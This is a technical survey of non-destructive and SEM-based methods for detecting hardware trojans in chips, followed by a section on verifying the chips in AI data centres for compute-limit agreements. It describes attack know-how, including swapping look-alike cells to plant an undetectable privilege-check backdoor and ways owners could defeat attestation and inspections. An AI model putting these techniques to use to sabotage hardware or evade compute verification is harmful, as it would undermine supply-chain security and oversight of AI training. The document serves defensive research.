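IRIS helps most at Level 1. Huang's example records a few kilobytes of network traffic and sends it out when it receives a secret message. Huang estimates that developing the chip would cost an attacker less than $300,000. The added blocks would be clearly visible in an infrared image. An attacker could easily find room for them. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes how Huang, with permission, added processor cores to unused space on a 22 nm chip that another company, Crossbar, had mostly designed. The processor takes up only a couple of percent of the chip's area.

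The level 2 example is a change to a processor that lets a program read memory it shouldn't have access to. Huang considers it "probably detectable" because design software would move neighbouring cells to make room. But a careful attacker could keep the existing cells in place and put the new ones where the layout has filler. An inspector might still notice the change on a 130 nm chip. Even A2, the charge-storing trojan from 2016, would cover about ten pixels in a sharp IRIS image of its 65 nm chip. On a 3 nm chip, it would probably be smaller than one pixel.

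The level 3 trojan changes perhaps a single via, so that an AES-256 circuit scrambles data twice instead of 14 times. Encryption and decryption still work together, and power use and timing look normal. IRIS can't detect this change, but an engineer can expose it by encrypting a known message with a known key and comparing the result with the output the standard specifies. The trojan would need extra logic to recognise this test and pass it. Huang's argument handles this case best, provided the chip allows such a test.

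Attackers could also wire up spare gates, which designers scatter around a chip for late repairs. IRIS would show nothing unusual because the gates were already there. Huang proposes connecting the spare gates to the scan chain, so that a test reveals when someone has used one. IRIS images don't show changes to doping, so the designer has to guard against them in other ways.

### Looking for hidden memory in 2026

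The Baochip-1x is a security chip that Huang designed to be easy to inspect with IRIS. In May 2026, bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* used the chip to study how much memory someone could hide in a 22 nm chip. A few kilobytes of extra memory would hardly affect the chip's size or power. A trojan could keep this memory switched off until software sent the right sequence of values, so searching for it with software would be hopeless.

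Even the smallest block of memory is large in an infrared image. The bits are too small to see, but the circuits that read and write each column are wide enough to count, so an extra column would stand out. In one block that stores 1,024 words of 32 bits, the image shows 16 of these circuits on each side, which matches the design.

Extra rows are harder to find because the rows are invisible. One more row in this block would hold 128 bits, enough for a copy of an encryption key. Someone who could change only the design would have to use a larger standard memory block, with extra circuitry that should be noticeable. A foundry insider could alter the block itself. Huang thinks an inspector would probably notice this at 22 nm, but he can't rule out a miss. The check therefore narrows an unlimited search to one for at most a few dozen bytes of extra memory. The published images came from a Hamamatsu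 laser microscope, though Huang says homemade equipment shows many of the same details and can easily reveal a whole extra block.

### Recognising cells by how they reflect light

Infrared imaging can identify a standard cell that is too small to resolve, because each type of cell contains a different pattern of metal and so reflects a different amount of infrared light. In Huang's images of chips made at 130 and 22 nm, flip-flops, inverters and other common types of cell appear as distinct blobs. Inspectors can work out from the layout file how bright each spot should be, then look for spots that don't match. Designers can make this easier by using filler cells that reflect strongly, so that replacing one with working logic leaves a dark spot.

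The preparation and limits are the same as for IRIS. Dirt, scratches and process variation change the brightness, and two types of cell may reflect nearly the same amount of light. Huang is trying to train a neural network to estimate the number of gates in a region and the uncertainty of that number, but warns that an attacker may be able to imitate the appearance of a particular gate. On a 3 nm chip, the brightness of each spot would depend on dozens of cells, so swapping one would barely change it.

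Optical fingerprints also don't detect trojans loaded into an FPGA, because the chip's physical gates stay the same whatever design it runs. An inspector has to find out how the gates are configured.

### Reading the state of idle transistors with a laser

Laser logic-state imaging (LLSI) can show whether transistors are on or off, even when nothing in the chip is switching. It works much like lock-in thermography, with reflected light in place of heat:

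1. The operator stops the chip's clock, so that every transistor stays as it is.
2. A signal generator makes the supply voltage rise and fall slightly, about 80,000 times a second.
3. A beam of infrared light scans the back of the chip. Mobile electric charge changes how silicon reflects light, and the rippling voltage changes the amount of charge in a transistor that is on differently from one that is off.
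4. A filter keeps only the part of the reflected light that varies at the same rate as the voltage. The result is a map of the chip's state.

Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, used LLSI to look for trojans in three FPGAs, two from Xilinx (28 and 20 nm) and one from Microchip (28 nm). They imaged a clean design with the clock stopped, changed the design, imaged it again with the clock stopped at the same point, and subtracted one image from the other. Their beam was about 1 µm wide, but they could detect small changes to the settings of a single logic element. On the 28 nm Xilinx chip they could also tell when a signal took a different route.

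They then added two published trojans to designs on that chip, one consisting of six extra gates and the other including a counter with 15 states. Both produced clear differences in the images, while two images of the same clean design did not differ clearly. To make the test demanding, they changed only the trojan and its connections and kept the rest of the circuit in the same place. But they compared the images by eye and reported no false positive rate.

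This could fill the gap in Huang's method, because a dormant trigger responds to the changing voltage like any other circuit, even if it doesn't switch. The inspector doesn't need to know what activates it. For chips with fixed circuits, Krachenfels and colleagues suggest comparing the image with the layout file instead of a golden chip. They also expect LLSI to reveal A2's capacitor and altered doping, since both affect how light reflects, but they didn't test this. LLSI could miss changes confined to the metal layers.

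Krachenfels and colleagues call the method non-invasive because the backs of most current FPGAs are easy to reach. That is fair for the silicon, but they had to modify the boards. Decoupling capacitors smooth out the ripple that LLSI needs, so the team removed all those of 0.1 µF or more from the main supply. On the Xilinx boards, they also disconnected the voltage regulator and soldered on a connector for their own. They cooled the Microchip device in a household freezer, then pried off its lid with a knife.

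Few owners would allow this on a working server. A manufacturer could instead test chips on a specially built board before assembly, but the scan is slow. Krachenfels and colleagues spent 2.1 to 5 milliseconds on each pixel. At 3.3 milliseconds per pixel and two pixels per micrometre, scanning an 800 mm² die would take about four months. On a 3 nm chip, the beam would also cover around 40 small gates at a time. LLSI is therefore more practical for checking one critical circuit on an older process than a whole AI processor.

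### Mapping currents with a diamond

Magnetic fields pass through silicon and plastic, so they can reveal currents that light can't reach. A coil measures the field in one place at a time, whereas a quantum diamond microscope records a whole area at once.

The sensor is a thin piece of diamond with many tiny defects, each made up of a nitrogen atom next to a missing carbon atom. Under green laser light the defects glow red. They glow less brightly when microwaves of the right frequency also hit them, and a magnetic field shifts that frequency:

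f = 2,870 MHz ± γB

B is the field along the defect's axis and γ is about 28 Hz per nanotesla (nT). An operator lays the diamond on the chip, sweeps the microwave frequency and films the glow. In each pixel, the frequencies at which the glow dims give the field at that point. The defects lie along four different axes, so the operator can also work out the field's direction.

In *Magnetic Field Fingerprinting of Integrated Circuit Activity with a Quantum Diamond Microscope*, Turner, Langellier and colleagues (2020) used a diamond sensor to map the magnetic fields over a 3.7 mm wide area of a 28 nm Xilinx FPGA. They programmed the chip with clusters of ring oscillators, simple circuits that switch constantly. Measuring along all four of the diamond's axes took about 20 minutes for each state of the chip. They tested one chip in its original package and another, still-working chip whose plastic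 they had dissolved with acid.

| | Opened package | Intact package |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from diamond to the top wiring | 5–10 µm | about 500 µm |
| Resolution | about 10 µm | about 500 µm |
| Noise | 20 nT | 2 nT |
| Number of active oscillators identified correctly | 100% of test images | 89% |

The resolution is worse with the package intact because fine magnetic patterns fade quickly with distance. A pattern that repeats every L micrometres falls to exp(−2πz/L) of its original strength at a distance of z micrometres. If the currents in the top wiring repeat every 70 µm, 41% of the pattern's strength remains at 10 µm. At 500 µm, only about 3 parts in 10<sup>20</sup> remain, which is too little for any amount of averaging to recover.

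The accuracy figures measure how well software trained on images of the same chips could distinguish seven known states, from no oscillators to 200. They are therefore weak evidence of how the method would handle process variation or unfamiliar trojans. Turner and colleagues could detect a single oscillator in the opened chip, where its field was about 200 nT, ten times the noise. They modelled 200 oscillators with a current of about 10 mA, or roughly 50 µA each, so the field from a circuit drawing 5 µA would be about as strong as the noise. A2's trigger draws at most about 0.5 µA, a tenth of that.

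*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes software that groups the magnetic images without labels showing which ones contain a trojan. The researchers tested it on FPGAs, using trojans they designed and others from TrustHub, a public collection. They acknowledge that a well-designed trojan would switch less and draw less current than a ring oscillator. The method could find an active trojan or one that changes how power flows through a whole region, but it would have difficulty detecting a small dormant one.

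Turner and colleagues measured from the front, where the thick power wires are. When a flip-chip is measured from the back, the silicon lies between the diamond and the circuits, so a sharp image requires thinning the die. Researchers have since tried the microscope on the back of a chip and on a chip made at 8 nm, in papers from 2020 and 2021 cited by *Measurement and Simulation of the Magnetic Fields from a 555 Timer* (2021) and *Quantum Diamond Microscope for Narrowband Magnetic Imaging* (2024). Measuring an AI processor would pose another difficulty, because the chip has to run while the diamond sits where the cooler normally goes.

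### Shields that also keep inspectors out

Thieves can look through the back of a chip just as inspectors can. Krachenfels and colleagues mention earlier work in which LLSI revealed an encryption key stored in a microcontroller's memory, so chip makers have good reason to cover the back.

In November 2026, AMD announced Versal TR, a line of tamper-resistant processors with programmable logic. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reprints the press release, AMD bonds a second die containing sensors over the entire back of the main one. If someone removes or tampers with the second die, the chip won't start. AMD calls these the first devices of their kind with built-in protection against attacks from the back. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists defence, critical infrastructure,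 data centre networking and financial technology as the target markets. AMD expects to have samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

The announcement doesn't discuss inspection, but the shield would almost certainly interfere with optical methods. IRIS and LLSI use nearly the same wavelengths as the attacks, so a shield that blocks the attacks would block them too. The protection die also has its own circuits, and their metal would reflect much of the light before it reached the main die. Removing the protection die would let the light through, but the chip would no longer start, making the inspection destructive in practice. Magnetic fields would still pass through the shield, but the extra distance would blur them. X-rays would also pass through, but the protection die's wiring would appear in the image.

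The shield is also one more piece of silicon that customers have to trust. Each Versal TR device has an unshielded counterpart that runs the same designs. Customers could inspect one of those, but that wouldn't show whether someone had altered the shielded chip that goes into service. A better compromise would be to let customers inspect each chip before the factory bonds the shield to it, though they would have to trust the factory not to swap the chip afterwards.

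Huang made the opposite choice with the Baochip-1x, which has a protective mesh and sensors for electrical attacks but leaves its back open to infrared light. This suits an owner who worries more about what the factory built than about a thief with a laser microscope. A bank that puts payment terminals in shops might prefer AMD's approach.

For the most advanced processors, the choice may disappear because chip makers are starting to move power wiring to the back of the die to leave more room for signals on the front. Huang says this metal makes IRIS impossible, and knows of no reliable alternative for such chips except X-ray ptychography. The suggested workaround is to keep the most important keys and encryption on a separate chip, made on an older process and designed for inspection. That could protect the keys, but it wouldn't help anyone check what is inside the main processor.

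## Comparing images of a chip with its design files, from 2022

To find a trojan in a sharp image of a chip, an inspector has to match the image with the design files. The best public tests of this matching all used SEM images, which required destroying the chips. The results still matter for non-destructive inspection because infrared and X-ray images have to be matched with the design files too, and they are usually blurrier.

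Such tests are rare. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering and analysing chip designs and found only 30 published sets of tools, images or other material. They could reproduce the key results from just seven. They attributed this partly to a lack of shared benchmarks and to legal limits on sharing design data.

### Four chips with ten changes each

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) ran the fullest public test. They assumed that the design was clean and that only the foundry, or someone who handled the chips in transit, might have altered it. Thorben Moos had designed four chips as a doctoral student, and foundries had made them at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, so the team had both the chips and their layout files.

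Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos changed the design files instead. This creates the same mismatch as if the foundry had changed the chip. Each file got ten changes at random positions, for a total of 40 among 3.4 million cells. In four of the ten places, the altered file had filler where the chip had a working cell, which imitates a foundry adding a gate to an empty spot. In the other six, it had the wrong type of working cell, which imitates a foundry swapping one cell for another. The researchers who had to find the changes, the blue team, didn't know where to look or what kind of cell to look for.

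They worked as follows:

1. They milled away the back of each chip and etched off the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, which exposed the layer of transistors and the lowest vias.
2. An SEM photographed this layer in several thousand overlapping tiles, and software joined the tiles together.
3. They flipped the design's coordinates, because the images showed the chip from behind, and stretched them to fit. Small errors in joining the tiles had turned the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid, so shifting and rotating weren't enough.
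4. They corrected the remaining errors by hand. The instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the team's published software, tell the user to check every fifth tile and note how far the outlines are from the cells. The software then estimates the offsets in between.
5. They cut out the image of every cell and scored it.

The scoring depended on the type of cell. Filler has almost no vias, so the software flagged any supposed filler cell with bright round spots the size of vias. For working cells, it took the first cell of each type as a template and measured how closely every other cell with that label resembled it. When this comparison wasn't clear enough, it compared only the vias.

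Puschner and colleagues give these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False positives among filler | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False positives among working cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
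| Time to take the images | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Time to run the software | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

Added cells were easy to find, even at 28 nm, because a gate looks nothing like filler, but swapped cells were harder to find. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false positives. A single hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, so a clean room would help.

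The perfect scores on individual chips are limited evidence because each chip had only six swaps. Pooling the three older chips gives stronger evidence, with 18 of 18 swaps detected. But the swaps were random, and a random pair of cells usually looks quite different, whereas an attacker could choose a pair that looks the same.

The images also don't show the wiring above the transistors. If a foundry rerouted a wire without changing a cell, this inspection would miss it, however good the images were.

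Taking the images is the slow part. At the 28 nm chip's rate, imaging an 800 mm² die would take one microscope about 3.4 years and, at the trial's average, produce some 40 terabytes of pictures. Walendy, e7p and Becker note in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that the imaging needs an advanced laboratory, but ordinary computers can handle the analysis. Other researchers can therefore easily try better software on the same pictures.

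### Reducing a cell to its vias

The trial did not explain why the 28 nm chip was so much harder. A better microscope would solve the problem if noisy images were the cause, but not if the cells themselves look more alike at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same images to find out.

They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, which show up as bright dots. For each type of cell, they took up to 50 examples, aligned them so that as many dots as possible matched, and kept the dots that appeared in most of them. This averaged out noise and dirt. A person then checked the resulting pattern for each type, and fewer than one in ten needed correcting.

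To compare two types, the software lays one pattern over the other in the position that gives the most matches. Two vias match if they are closer together than half the smallest spacing the process allows. The score is

S = matched vias / (matched vias + unmatched vias)

The worked example compares two versions of a two-input OR gate. Of 16 vias, 12 match. Two of the other four exist in only one of the cells, and the last two, one from each cell, are too far apart to count as a match. The score is 12/16, or 0.75. Scores range from 0 for cells with nothing in common to 1 for cells with identical patterns.

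The same score can detect trojans. Puschner's team had flagged cells that matched their own type badly, so a speck of dirt could cause a false positive. Dorschel and colleagues flag a cell only if it matches some other type clearly better. A speck that looks like an extra via lowers the cell's score against every type by about the same amount, so it rarely makes another type match better.

With this method they found all 24 swapped cells. The false positives among working cells were more mixed:

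| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Via positions | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 65 nm images contain bright spots that the software mistook for vias. Dorschel and colleagues write that false positives fell on three of the four chips, but by their own figures, false positives fell on only two. They recommend using both methods together, because an image that causes an error in one may not cause an error in the other. With the improvement, about one in 16 cells flagged at 28 nm is a real swap. At the same rate, an 800 mm² die would still produce about 76,000 false positives.

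Others are trying to recover the shapes in the layout with neural networks. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) used acid to strip an internet-connected device's microprocessor down to its transistor gates. Their network turned noisy SEM images into clean drawings of the cells and detected altered shapes with over 91% accuracy. They imaged a square 156 µm wide, less than 0.2% of the die. If the network wrongly flagged 9% of unaltered shapes, a chip with a million shapes would give about 90,000 false positives. The network was also trained with the correct layout as a guide. If it were given that layout during an inspection, it might draw what should be there and leave out the trojan.

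### Pairs that look identical

Dorschel and colleagues also used the via score to compare all pairs of cell types that have the same width but different functions, since an attacker can swap these without moving their neighbours. The average score was 0.35 at 90 nm and 0.37 at both 65 and 40 nm, but 0.5 at 28 nm. Because averaging removes most of the noise, this suggests that the cells on the 28 nm chip really do resemble one another more.

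Some pairs scored a perfect 1:

| Process | Pairs with a score of 1 | Which cells |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0 (highest score 0.97) | XOR and XNOR came closest |
| 40 nm | 1 | Tie-high and tie-low |
| 28 nm | 5 | Four pairs of inverter and buffer, one of XOR and XNOR |

In each of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. An inverter flips a signal, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. A two-input XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they agree. A tie-high cell always outputs 1, and a tie-low cell always outputs 0. Such pairs are useful to an attacker because swapping one cell for the other can reverse a decision the chip makes.

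Dorschel and colleagues then estimated how often an inspector would miss such a swap. They took every cell belonging to one of the ten most similar pairs on each chip and tested it as if the layout file had labelled it as the other cell in the pair. At 28 nm, their method missed most swaps within the five identical pairs and far fewer from the sixth pair on. At 90 nm, it failed only on the identical pair. At 65 nm, where the images were poor, it missed at most about a fifth of swaps for eight of the ten pairs and about half for the other two. The older template method missed nearly all of the 90 nm swaps.

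The five pairs at 28 nm involve nine types of cell because one buffer appears in two pairs. By the published counts, these types make up about 9,600 of the chip's 1.47 million cells, or 0.7%. The method can still check more than 99% of the chip, but a well-informed attacker would use the cells it can't check.

Dorschel and colleagues predict that the problem will get worse on newer processes, whose layouts are more regular. That's plausible, but the only evidence is one 28 nm library. The three older libraries show no steady trend, and the 40 nm library had the fewest pairs of very similar cells. Dorschel and colleagues also cite Liu, Wang and others, who found many similar cells but no identical via patterns in a 55 nm library.

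### A backdoor made of two swapped cells

To see what an attacker could do with these pairs, Dorschel and colleagues laid out Ibex, an open-source processor core, on the 65 and 28 nm processes. They swapped three XOR and XNOR cells in one version and two inverters and buffers in the other. They targeted the circuit that checks whether a program may perform a restricted operation. After the swap, the circuit always allows the operation, so any program can read protected memory or skip the checks on the startup software.

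The attack needs no new wires because the vias and the connections on the lowest metal layers line up exactly. Nobody manufactured the altered processors. The demonstration consists of finished layouts and simulations, plus existing SEM images of the same cell types to show what an inspector would see.

This is a convincing attack on imaging, but an ordinary test would probably catch it. A tester only has to run a program that tries to read protected memory and check whether the processor blocks the attempt. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that such a program would make the backdoor obvious. A version that stayed dormant would need a trigger, and therefore many more swapped cells.

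The study included no electrical tests, so it's unclear what power or timing measurements would show. A buffer is usually two inverters in a row, so swapping it for a single inverter changes the delay along that path, perhaps by enough to measure. All the results on look-alike cells come from one set of SEM images taken from the back of the chip. A method that shows doping might tell some of the look-alikes apart.

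The remedy is to leave the look-alike cells out of sensitive designs. For the 28 nm processor, Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use any of the nine types. This increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and changed its timing by 0.047%. A foundry could still put one of the banned cells on the chip, but that cell would no longer match any cell in the design. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to give every cell in a library a different via pattern.

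The overhead is small enough that the designer of a security chip has little reason not to do it. It doesn't help with existing chips, and it only works if someone eventually compares the chip with its layout.

### Whether X-rays could separate the pairs

The SEM images show vias and the insulating trenches between transistors. An X-ray image made by ptychography also shows the wires, so it might separate some cells that the SEM can't. Dorschel and colleagues didn't test this, but they think an image of the lowest metal layer could help separate cells that do quite different jobs, such as a similar-looking inverter and NOR gate at 40 nm. They expect little or no difference in that layer between the XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nm.

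Still, two cells that behave differently must differ physically somewhere. The tie-high and tie-low cells are probably the easiest to tell apart, because one connects its output to the positive supply and the other to ground, and that difference should appear in the metal.

It is less certain that X-rays can tell inverters from buffers. A buffer needs an internal link from its first inverter to its second. If that link is in the metal, a resolution of about 20 nm should be enough to see it on a 28 nm chip. But designers can also make short connections in polysilicon, the material of the transistor gates on many older processes. Silicon and the silicon dioxide around it differ by only about 5% in electron density, which is roughly the accuracy of ptychography, so the image could easily miss a thin strip of polysilicon. XOR and XNOR cells could be hard to tell apart for the same reason. X-rays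 can't distinguish cells that differ only in doping.

Scan time limits this to small areas. At the speed of the detailed 2019 scan, covering the 28 nm chip would take about five years, compared with 36 hours for the SEM. A single 60-hour scan would cover about 1,900 of the chip's cells. That could be enough for one critical circuit, which the inspector could locate using the layout file.

### Who has the layout file

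These comparisons require the layout file, which most people who want to check a chip don't have. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cyber agency, describes how a design changes hands. The company that owns the design may produce the layout itself or leave this to an outside design house, which often adds the test circuitry too. The finished layout then goes to the foundry, and the customer receives only the chip.

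The customer doesn't have the reference design files, but the foundry, which is usually the main suspect, does. Even the design's owner may have to rely on a layout that another company produced. If that company added a trojan, the chip will match the file and the comparison won't reveal it.

Designers keep layouts secret because a competitor could use one to copy the chip. Layout files also contain the exact shapes of the foundry's standard cells, which foundries keep secret too. Foundries supply these shapes to designers in a process design kit (PDK), normally under a confidentiality agreement. Puschner, Moos and colleagues had to work around this secrecy too, so the files in their public dataset contain only the outline of each cell and a code name for its type (*Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*).

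That reduced file was the only layout information Dorschel and colleagues used to find the swapped cells. A designer could give an inspector a similar file without revealing the wiring or the foundry's cell shapes. But then the inspector has to learn from the chip itself what each type of cell looks like. If the foundry had swapped every cell of one type, the learned pattern would be wrong and none of them would stand out. One of the look-alike types at 28 nm appears only once on the chip, so there is nothing to compare it with. Dorschel and colleagues advise checking rare types by hand.

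Cryptography might eventually let someone check a design without seeing it. *BlindMarket* (2026) proposes a system for companies that want to verify ready-made circuit blocks before paying for them, when the sellers fear that buyers will steal the design. But the system works on a block's logic, and matching a hidden layout with terabytes of noisy images would be a different and probably much harder problem.

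### Open process kits

A few foundries have published their PDKs, so a designer can release a complete layout without breaking an agreement. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) lists kits from GlobalFoundries at 180 nm, SkyWater and the German institute IHP at 130 nm, and ICsprout at 55 nm. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) adds a SkyWater kit at 90 nm. Researchers can also download ASAP7, a kit for a predicted 7 nm process, but no foundry makes chips with it.

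These kits are good enough to design a chip that can run Linux, such as the one *Basilisk* (2024) describes for IHP's 130 nm process. Its hardware design, design tools and startup software are public, so anyone can check each step from the code to the layout, then compare a finished chip with that layout.

An open PDK also lets designers look for similar cells before they make a chip. Dorschel and colleagues say their score works just as well with via positions taken from a PDK, so nobody has to dissect a chip first. Outsiders can write better cell libraries too. *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130nm Developed by Students* (2026) presents new cells for the IHP process. A similar project could give every cell its own via pattern.

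The coarseness of these processes helps non-destructive inspection. Huang's infrared images already show individual gates at 130 nm, so an inspector with a public layout could check where the gates are on a working chip. This would suit the separate key-storing chip that Huang suggests, but not an AI processor, because the finest of the manufacturable kits is many generations behind 3 nm. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets* notes that only the advanced foundries can change that, by publishing their kits. Commercial design software also still clearly outperforms the open tools.

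### Comparing chips without a file

An inspector without the layout can only compare chips with each other and faces the golden-chip problem again, because a change the foundry made to every chip won't stand out. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues tried this kind of comparison in 2018 on the chip from a smart card, in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*. Without the layout, they used a slow, high-quality SEM image of a chip they assumed to be clean as the reference. They drew several trojans into a quick, noisy image, and software marked where the two images differed in brightness, contrast or structure.

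The quick scan matters because imaging times vary widely. For a die 1.5 mm on a side, Vashistha and colleagues list settings that take from six seconds to eleven days. The fastest settings produce images too blurred to be useful. But once an inspector has one excellent reference image, the images of the other chips can be much worse and still reveal a change.

Another option is to reconstruct the missing file. *Patentstreit* (von Rekowski, 2026) describes how the Fraunhofer institute EMFT in Munich strips chips layer by layer, photographs them with electron and X-ray microscopes, and converts the images to GDSII. The institute uses this to look for patent infringement as well as tampering. But the reconstructed file records what the foundry made, so it includes any trojan the foundry put in. Engineers could find that trojan only by working out what the circuit does and noticing a part that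 shouldn't be there.

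## Checking which chips an AI data centre contains, from 2023

An AI data centre can hold a hundred thousand processors. Someone checking them usually has no layout file and can't take the machines away for long. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a government might still check them to enforce a limit on the size of the AI models that anyone may train. A verifier, such as a regulator or another country, inspects chips that belong to a prover, such as a company or a state. Shavit assumes that the prover would break the limit if it could still appear to comply.

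The verifier first has to decide what it wants to know about the hardware. There are at least four possible questions, and each needs different evidence:

| Question | Evidence | How an owner or attacker could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| How many accelerators (the processors that do the AI work) are there? | Counting on site, customs records, power use | Undeclared sites, dummy servers |
| Are they the declared model? | Markings, speed tests, X-ray images of the package | False labels, a faster chip that runs slowly on purpose |
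| Are they the same units as before? | Serial numbers, cryptographic keys, physical fingerprints, seals and cameras | Moved labels, copied keys |
| Are their circuits unmodified? | Images compared with the layout file, chain of custody from the factory onward | Trojans that the images don't show, insiders at the factory |

A site can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, it could contain exactly the 10,000 accelerators its owner declared, all of the right model and all present at the last visit, and every one could still contain a trojan.

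### Counting accelerators and identifying the model

Counting chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could begin immediately if the owner lets them in, but it doesn't reveal chips at undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can now train a model together.

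*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to check a data centre from outside, including infrared satellite images, customs records and power use. Power use gives only a rough count of the chips. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each accelerator, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts. That suggests about 67,000 accelerators, but a 5% error would be more than 3,000 accelerators. The paper also points out that an owner could hide a data centre's electricity use by putting it inside a power plant.

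Even an inspector in the room can mistake dummy servers, like those alleged in the 2026 diversion case, for real ones. A speed test would expose dummies and relabelled older chips, but it only establishes the minimum a chip can do, so an owner could hide computing power by slowing down a better chip to match the declared one. An X-ray of the package would be more useful in that case, because it shows the size of the die and the number of memory stacks.

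### Serial numbers, keys and fingerprints

Shavit's inspectors start with serial numbers to check whether the same units are still in place. Makers often burn a serial number into each chip, where software can read it, and print it on the outside. If the inspector asks for a particular chip and the prover produces it, the prover hasn't secretly sold it. But a serial number isn't secret. Someone can move a label, and altered firmware can report any number.

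A cryptographic key is much harder to imitate:

1. During manufacture, the maker stores a secret key in the chip. It enters the matching public key in a registry, next to the serial number.
2. The inspector sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip uses its secret key to compute a signature for that number.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the public key from the registry.

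A recording of an old reply is useless because the random number changes every time. At a tenth of a second per chip, a verifier could query 100,000 chips one after another in under three hours, so it would not need to pick a sample.

The registry is useful on its own. If two sites present the same key, someone has copied it. If a maker has shipped 500,000 chips and the declared sites account for 480,000, the verifier knows that 20,000 are missing, but not where they went. Shavit considers such a registry practical because so few companies make advanced AI chips. But it only covers chips that someone has entered in it, and hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already gone to customers by 2023.

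Physical fingerprints identify a chip by its process variation rather than by a stored secret. When a memory circuit starts up, for example, tiny differences between the transistors in each cell decide whether it settles at 0 or 1. Suppose the inspector records 256 of these bits, and about 10% of them change from one start to the next. A different chip would disagree on about half. If the inspector accepts up to 64 differences, the same chip will nearly always pass, while a different one has less than a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of passing.

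The chip reports its own start-up pattern, so altered firmware could supply a recorded copy. An inspector can avoid this by photographing an external feature, such as the random texture of the package under a microscope, but that identifies the package and not necessarily the die inside. Either way, a match only shows that this is the same unit the inspector saw before, so a chip altered before the first visit would still match.

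### Why a valid key leaves the rest of the chip unproved

The signature depends only on the secret key and the random number. The circuit that computes it takes up a very small part of the die, so an attacker could add a trojan to the memory controller, for instance, and the chip would still produce the correct signature.

Many processors also sign a short digest of the firmware they are running, which is the basis of attestation. This catches ordinary changes to the firmware. A hardware trojan could evade this check by leaving the firmware unchanged or, because the chip calculates the digest itself, by substituting the expected digest.

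An attacker who extracts the key can also use any computer to answer on the chip's behalf. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's attestation, and relies on inspectors to notice. Shavit argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if the maker adds packaging that shows tampering. This argument was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now, because in 2025 people used memory-bus interposers to obtain attestation keys without opening the processor.

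Seals and cameras can establish that nobody has touched a chip since it left the factory, but they can't detect a trojan added at the factory. Shavit raises a similar worry about firmware, which is that the chip maker might collude with the prover and approve a version with a backdoor. The verifier has to inspect the circuits themselves to find out whether they are sound.

### How many chips to inspect

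Physical inspection is slow, so the verifier can check only a sample of the chips. Shavit argues that a large training run needs many chips, so a random sample will probably include at least one of them. Under the proposal, each chip's firmware would occasionally record a digest of the model in its memory, at moments the prover can't predict. One record would be enough for the verifier to start asking the prover how it trained that model.

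Shavit works through an example with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100. A training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, completed in 30 days, would occupy around 1,270 of them, or one in 7,900. Inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000 a year, to have a 90% chance of catching it. If one inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Larger runs are easier to catch because they involve more chips.

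At that pace, an inspector has about two hours per chip, which is enough to read the serial number, copy the records and look for signs of tampering, but not to image the circuits.

The same reasoning applies to tampering. Let f be the fraction of the fleet that someone has altered, and n the number of chips the verifier inspects. A randomly chosen chip is sound with probability 1 − f, so all n are sound with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

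P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of the chips are altered, inspecting 299 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. The number needed barely changes whether the owner has 10,000 chips or a million.

The formula overestimates the inspections needed to find rare tampering because it is based on an infinite fleet. For one altered chip among 100,000, it gives nearly 300,000 inspections, about three times the number of chips. If inspectors never examine the same chip twice, n inspections have an n/100,000 chance of including the altered one, so they need 95,000 inspections for a 95% chance.

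Both calculations assume that an inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the method does so only with probability d, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − d·f)<sup>n</sup>

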